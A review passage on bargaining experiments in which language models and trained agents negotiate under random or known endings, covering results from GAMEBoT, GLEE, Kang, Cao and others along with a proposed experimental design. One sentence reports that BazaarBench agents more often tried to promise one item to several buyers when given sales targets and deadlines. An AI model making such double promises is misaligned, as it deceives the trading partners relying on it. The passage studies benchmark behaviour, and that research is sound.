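Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested a language model under an ending rule much like GAMEBoT's, applied to repeated play between the same two players. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played 200 guaranteed rounds of a simple game, then continued after each round with probability 0.75. This adds only three rounds on average, but it removes the known last round, from which players could reason backward to not cooperating at all.

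Kang used five games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player loses 5. Cooperation can be sustained if the chance of another round is at least 0.4, so 0.75 is high enough. Another was a market in which a seller chooses high or low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy without knowing the quality. Of the five games, this is the closest to honesty about values, since a seller who passes off low quality as high gains once and may lose the buyer's trust.

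The model played each game in three ways. In the basic version, it chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the "predict-then-act" version, it predicted the opponent's next action before choosing its own. In the planning version, it inferred which of several listed strategies the opponent was following, simulated how its own possible strategies would do against it, and chose accordingly. Kang proves that agents who learn their opponents' strategies and plan ahead this way eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, while agents who predict only the next action are guaranteed only to reach an equilibrium of the single round.

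The prompts described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect that the opponent might follow it. The table shows how often play matched that strategy in rounds 190 to 200, over 20 runs of each game.

| Version | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned from noisy private feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0% in all five games | 0–10% |
| Predict-then-act | 0% in all five games | 0–15% |
| Planning | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

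In the prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, the two simpler versions ended up at mutual defection in every run. An agent that considers only the current round defects whatever the chance of ending, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in that round. The chance of continuing matters only to a player that weighs what it would lose later by defecting.

The planning version did what the theory allows, but the experiment gives little evidence that the random ending was the reason. Every scored round except the last was certain to be followed by another, so the results show how the model plays before the risk of ending begins. The cooperative strategy in the prisoner's dilemma punishes a defection for three rounds. Defecting in round 190 would gain 2 points and lose at least 9 over the next three rounds, which are all certain to be played. In round 200, the average loss falls to about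 5 points, but that is still enough to deter a player who plans ahead.

Kang also designed a control with a known last round, which could show whether the planning version would defect as that round approached, but reported results only for the random ending. Because the prompts named the cooperative strategy, the results show that the model can follow such a strategy when directed to, but not whether two bargaining agents would become honest on their own.

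## Language models and trained agents under random endings

Cao and colleagues trained their agents under both the fixed limit of 10 turns and the random limit that replaced it, which allows an unusually direct comparison of known and random endings.

### Agents trained under both endings

Cao and colleagues used small neural networks that learned by trial and error. "Selfish" agents learned from their own points, and "prosocial" agents learned from the pair's total. The table covers pairs that could exchange both offers and free-form messages. The joint reward is the pair's total divided by the highest total any division could have given them.

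| Agents | Joint reward, fixed limit of 10 turns | Turns taken | Joint reward, random limit of 4 to 10 turns | Turns taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.76 | 10.0 | 0.87 | 3.4 |
| Prosocial | 0.96 | 9.1 | 0.92 | 3.0 |

Under the fixed limit, the selfish agents used every turn, as the first mover's tactic of stalling and then making a lopsided offer requires. Under the random limit, they settled after 3.4 turns on average. In theory, patient players should agree by turn 4, the first turn on which talks could end.

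The joint reward probably rose because deals became less lopsided. An agent that takes nearly everything also takes items that the other agent values more, which lowers the joint reward. The agents also made concessions under the random limit. When they could exchange only offers, the first mover ended up with 0.24 less than its opening offer would have given it, and the second mover with 0.18 less, on a scale where 1 is the whole pool.

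Prosocial agents had no reason to exploit each other, and the random limit lowered their joint reward slightly. With 10 guaranteed turns, they had time to signal what they valued through their offers. A random ending can therefore leave cooperative players less time than they need to find good trades.

The selfish agents earned much of their reward without negotiating. Selfish pairs that could see neither offers nor messages still reached 0.77 under the random limit, against 0.23 under the fixed one. The random limit was both less predictable and shorter on average. Training agents with a fixed limit of 7 turns would show how much the length mattered.

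### A family of games with an adjustable ending

*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) describes a family of games called Barg(T, ε, γ). Two players alternate offers over a pool of items. Each player has private values for each kind of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. T is the maximum number of rounds, and ε is the chance that the game ends in any round. γ is a discount factor, so a deal in round t is worth γ^t times its face value. Unlike GAMEBoT's rule, this one has no safe rounds if ε is above zero.

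They compared two members of the family. Barg(10, 0, 1) has a known last round and no penalty for waiting, while Barg(30, 0.125, 0.935) has a 12.5% chance of ending and a 6.5% loss of value in each round. In the second game, waiting one round therefore reduces a deal's expected value to 0.875 × 0.935, or about 0.82, of its value now. This is close to the factor of 0.8 in GAMEBoT's risky rounds. If the players knew each other's values, the first proposer would in theory get 55%, and the 30-round limit would hardly matter.

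Li and Wellman entered 17 strategies, of which 14 came from training algorithms and three were simple fixed rules. "Tough" never agrees and always asks for as much as possible, and "Soft" accepts any offer. The table shows each strategy's average points against the whole field.

| Strategy | Barg(10, 0, 1) | Barg(30, 0.125, 0.935) |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.02 | 2.69 |
| Soft | 3.77 | 4.35 |
| Trained strategy with the best overall ranking | 6.16 | 6.15 |

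Refusing every offer did better than accepting every offer when there was no penalty for waiting, and much worse when there was. The penalty also moved a training method that produces agents quick to agree from 14th to 6th in Li and Wellman's ranking, which orders strategies by how much a player loses by using them against opponents in equilibrium. The top four methods were the same in both games, so strong agents adapted to either ending.

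The random ending may not have caused the difference in results, because the maximum length and the discounting changed too. Barg(30, 0, 0.82) would give agents that maximise average points almost the same incentives as the second game. A more useful comparison would keep T at 30 and change only the penalty for waiting.

### GAMEBoT's results

The evidence from language models under GAMEBoT's own rule is older than most of the evidence below. Lin and colleagues tested 17 models released in 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced with far stronger ones. Each model played 340 matches, including 20 against a player that moved at random.

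For every move, a program checked whether the model had correctly calculated what the opponent's latest offer was worth to it and what its own new offer was worth. Each calculation takes three multiplications and two additions.

| Model | Outcome score | Opponent's offer valued correctly | Own offer valued correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 55% | 58% |
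| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 40% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 0.10 | 45% | 36% |
| Gemini-Pro | −0.15 | 7% | 3% |
| Random moves | −0.47 | | |

Only GPT-4o mini valued the opponent's offer correctly more than half the time, though some answers marked wrong may just have been in the wrong format. Valuation errors matter more than the 20% chance of ending, because a model that misjudges an offer by half its value can't tell whether to expect the 25% improvement that would justify the risk of refusing.

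The outcome scores range from −1 to 1. Some are negative, so they can't be points divided by 30, because no player can earn less than 0 points in this game. The scores also don't separate failed talks from poor deals. Nor can the failure rate be worked out from the average length of 8 turns, which could come from many matches that ended around round 8 or from a mixture of quick deals and long standoffs.

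Lin and colleagues later added five newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, but tested them only on Connect Four.

### One match in detail

Lin and colleagues print one match, between GPT-4o mini as player 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as player 2. The three kinds of item were worth 9, 1 and 2 points a unit to GPT-4o mini and 10, 5 and 0 to Claude. The table gives the true value of each offer.

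| Round | Proposer | Points for GPT-4o mini | Points for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o mini | 24 | 10 |
| 2 | Claude | 8 | 30 |
| 3 | GPT-4o mini | 16 | 15 |
| 4 | Claude | 11 | 20 |
| 5 | GPT-4o mini | 23 | 5 |
| 6 | Claude | 14 | 15 |
| 7 | GPT-4o mini | 22 | 10 |
| 8 | Claude | 14 | 15 |

GPT-4o mini accepted the last offer. Claude had refused 15 points in round 3 and settled for 15 in round 8, so it gained nothing from the five extra rounds. GPT-4o mini ended up with 2 points fewer than it would have had in round 3, because the two rounds' divisions differ only by one unit of the third kind, which is worthless to Claude.

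The two main reasons GPT-4o mini gave for accepting were that the game had reached a stage where the risk of its ending was increasing, and that the offer was worth 23 points to it, well above half. The offer was actually worth 14 points. The 9-point error equals the value of one unit of the first kind, so the model may have counted two of those units instead of one.

The mistake probably decided the outcome, because the prompt advises models to consider refusing anything below 15. The offer's true value of 14 also makes refusing much easier to justify. If refusing carried a 20% risk of ending the game, GPT-4o mini would have needed to expect more than 17.5 points from continuing, compared with 28.75 for an offer worth 23.

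As the first section noted, a better deal would have given GPT-4o mini one unit of the first kind and all five of the third, for scores of 19 and 20 points. Suppose GPT-4o mini had refused in round 8 and proposed this deal in round 9, and that if Claude rejected it, the players would have returned to 14 and 15 in the next round if talks survived. If the refusal in round 8 carried no risk of ending the talks, the proposal would have been worthwhile for GPT-4o mini if Claude was at least 36% likely to accept. If the refusal already carried a 20% risk, Claude would have had to be at least 81% likely to accept. The models' instructions don't make clear which applied.

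GPT-4o mini also had little chance of spotting the trade, because Claude's offers suggested that it wanted the worthless third kind of item. Claude asked for four units of it in round 4 and three in rounds 6 and 8. The prompt suggests hiding valued items early on but warns that this is a little risky. Here the two models together scored 29 of a possible 40 points, or 0.73 on Cao and colleagues' scale.

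Lin and colleagues use the match to illustrate their finding that Claude was better at breaking stalemates by trying more cooperative offers, while GPT-4o mini was greedier and so more likely to end with no deal against uncooperative opponents. Claude's demands did fall, from 30 to 20 to 15, but only by round 6, before there was any risk of a random ending. GPT-4o mini also had the second-highest score of the 17 in this game, so its greed can't have hurt its results much overall.

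### Known deadlines

More recent models reach agreement much sooner when the rules penalize delay from the start. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer who privately knew whether demand was high or low bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. Talks could last at most ten rounds, and both sides got nothing without a deal. Both could see in the prompt how much value each would lose per round.

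The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, after 2.98 rounds on average, when in theory they should have taken 1.25. The strongest models never failed to agree but took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, while the weakest took 2.75 and failed in 3.2% of negotiations. The weakest also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. So the arithmetic problems in GAMEBoT's older models had largely disappeared from the better models of 2026.

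| Value left after each round, buyer and seller | Average rounds |
|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 3.39 |
| 70% and 90% | 3.09 |
| 90% and 40% | 2.82 |
| 40% and 90% | 2.63 |

Deals came sooner when delay hurt one side more than the other, as theory predicts, but the effect was modest. A buyer who loses 60% of a deal's value per round should accept almost any price. Liang and Xu note that a discount factor can also represent a risk of breakdown, though they don't rely on this interpretation. Under that interpretation, their results suggest that these models would also settle a little sooner when the risk is higher. But a random ending would expose both sides to the same risk, whereas most of these treatments penalised one side more.

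These results do not resemble the deadline effect in people, since the average deal came seven rounds before the limit. GAMEBoT's matches lasted longer, probably in part because they could not end at random in the early rounds and the prompt recommended aggressive demands during those rounds.

Models have more trouble with a time limit than with a limit on the number of rounds. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they were told the limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when every message included the time left.

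The same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was 5 to 9 turns. At its average message length, 240 seconds leave time for about six messages, so the clock did not make the negotiation much shorter than the turn limits did. The agents could negotiate, but like the absent-minded responder in the theory, they didn't act on the time running out.

The countdown multiplied the odds that a model would accept a given offer by more than six, but it hardly changed the value of the offers the models made.

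In follow-up experiments, Sehgal and colleagues changed what the models were told.

| Information about time | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 43% | 2% | 16% |
| Limit stated once, with an instruction to track time | 56% | 36% | 14% |
| Countdown with every message | 70% | 24% | 35% |

The percentages are deals closed. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed even more deals when, instead of a countdown, it got a reminder on every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency, with no number given. A sentence of advice can therefore change when models settle even if the rules stay the same, which is a reason to interpret GAMEBoT's results cautiously.

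GAMEBoT avoids the clock problem. It counts in rounds, and the models see the history of the negotiation at every move.

*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which language-model agents trade on behalf of individuals. When the prompts included sales targets and deadlines, the number of deals the tested agents committed to rose from 1,457 to 1,921. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, with increases for all five models. Relative to the number of deals, the increase was smaller, from about one attempt per 21 deals to one per 18. The targets and deadlines were added at the same time, so either could be responsible.

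*TERMS-Bench* (2026) builds deadline pressure into the opponent, a programmed counterpart whose willingness to accept offers depends on a deadline clock. The clock follows a square-root function, which spreads the pressure over the later part of the talks instead of concentrating it in the last round. In GAMEBoT, by contrast, the risk of the talks ending jumps from zero to 20% and stays there.

### Endings that the players don't know

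*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in natural language, includes a bargaining game in which two players alternate offers over a sum of money that loses value with each round. In some versions the players don't know when the game will end, but the ending isn't random. A competition built on the benchmark used the same rules, and its games with hidden endings stopped near round 99.

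Two teams in the competition handled the unknown ending differently. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, built an agent from fixed rules, with no language model. It treats a hidden ending as a 3% chance of ending after every round. The 3% was a judgment call, but with it the theory has a single solution when neither player loses anything by waiting, instead of many. The first proposer's share is then 0.51. If the proposer loses nothing by waiting and the opponent loses 10% per round, the standard formula gives the proposer the whole sum, and adding the 3% risk reduces the share to 0.83.

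Their agent still did not demand such shares. Scores in the competition depend on how a player's payoff compares with what others earned in the same position, and most players settled near an even split. Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 logged games with different versions of the agent. The version that played only the equilibrium ended 30% to 34% of the replays without a deal, and a version that insisted on an even split ended about 20% that way. The final version failed to reach a deal in at most 0.15%. The replays include games with known endings as well as hidden ones, and the simulated opponents soon stop conceding, so the failure rates may be too high.

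The opponents in the logs included language-model agents and people, and many did not disclose which they were. Of the 19,454 opponents that both accepted and refused offers from the agent, 93% acted as if they had a fixed minimum share throughout the game. Under hidden endings with private information, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of exactly half, but only 61% of offers of 48%. Like the people in the laboratory experiments, they seem to have treated half as special. Opponents that lost more by waiting accepted smaller shares, but the difference was much smaller than the theory predicts.

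In *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, Arnold (2026) used a solver to choose the numbers and a language model only to write messages. The solver works backward from the last round when that round is known, and otherwise uses the formula for a game with no last round. When the players lost little by waiting, backward induction gave demands that swung up and down with the number of rounds left, so Arnold blended its answers with the formula's and gave backward induction full weight only near the deadline. In games with a hidden ending, the solver also kept shares between 30% and 70%.

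Arnold found that holding out was dangerous even when the solver's results supported it, because the games did end. The agent therefore accepts any offer worth at least 10% of the sum from round 90, and any positive offer from round 97. It finished 55th of 198 teams, and its best bargaining rating was just below the field's median. Estimating each opponent's patience during the game added almost nothing to its average score against simulated opponents.

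Players can learn where a hidden cap is, but they can't learn when a random ending will come. Both teams found out from completed games roughly where the cap was, and then bargained under a slightly uncertain deadline. An opponent that knew Arnold's rule could wait until round 97 and offer almost nothing. This would help the opponent only if it lost very little by waiting, since a player who loses 5% per round has less than 1% of the original value left by round 97. With a constant chance of ending, players have no such round to wait for, however many games they study.

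### Testing whether the rule makes models cooperate

Lin and colleagues' results don't show whether the random ending makes players more cooperative, as it was meant to. They do not appear to have run the game with any other ending, and the prompt also advises models to consider cooperating more after round 8. A model that concedes in round 9 could be responding to the risk of the game ending or following that advice.

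Advice of this kind affects play. Lin and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o play tic-tac-toe against each other, one given their full strategic prompt and the other told to output only a move. The copy with the full prompt won 18 of 20 games. The researchers ran this comparison only for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the risk and the advice independently while keeping the item pools and values the same.

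| Version | Chance of ending after round 8 | Advice to cooperate | Concessions if models respond to the risk | Concessions if models follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMEBoT's | 20% | After round 8 | From round 8 or 9 | From round 9 |
| No advice | 20% | None | From round 8 or 9 | No change at that point |
| Early advice | 20% | After round 4 | From round 8 or 9 | From round 5 |
| Almost no risk | 1% | After round 8 | Little change | From round 9 |

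Every version except the first should also drop the advice to be aggressive early and to refuse anything under 15 points, because both encourage models to wait. The rules should specify which refusal is the first to carry a risk of ending the bargaining. The program should also supply the correct value of every offer, so that arithmetic errors don't hide the effect of that risk.

About 200 matches per version would be enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 20% one by the usual statistical standards. That is ten times as many as GAMEBoT uses for each pair of models. A tester could reduce the noise by skipping the random endings, letting every match run to a deal, and then multiplying the points by 0.8 for each refusal that risked ending the talks.

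The experiment should measure two kinds of cooperation. Players can settle instead of holding out, which the failure rate and the round of agreement capture, and they can find trades that benefit both, which the joint reward captures. In the printed match the models settled but missed the trade that would have benefited both. A random ending gives players a direct reason to settle, but it could help or hurt their search for such trades. Cao and colleagues' selfish agents did better with a random ending, while their prosocial agents, which had the most use for extra time, did slightly worse.
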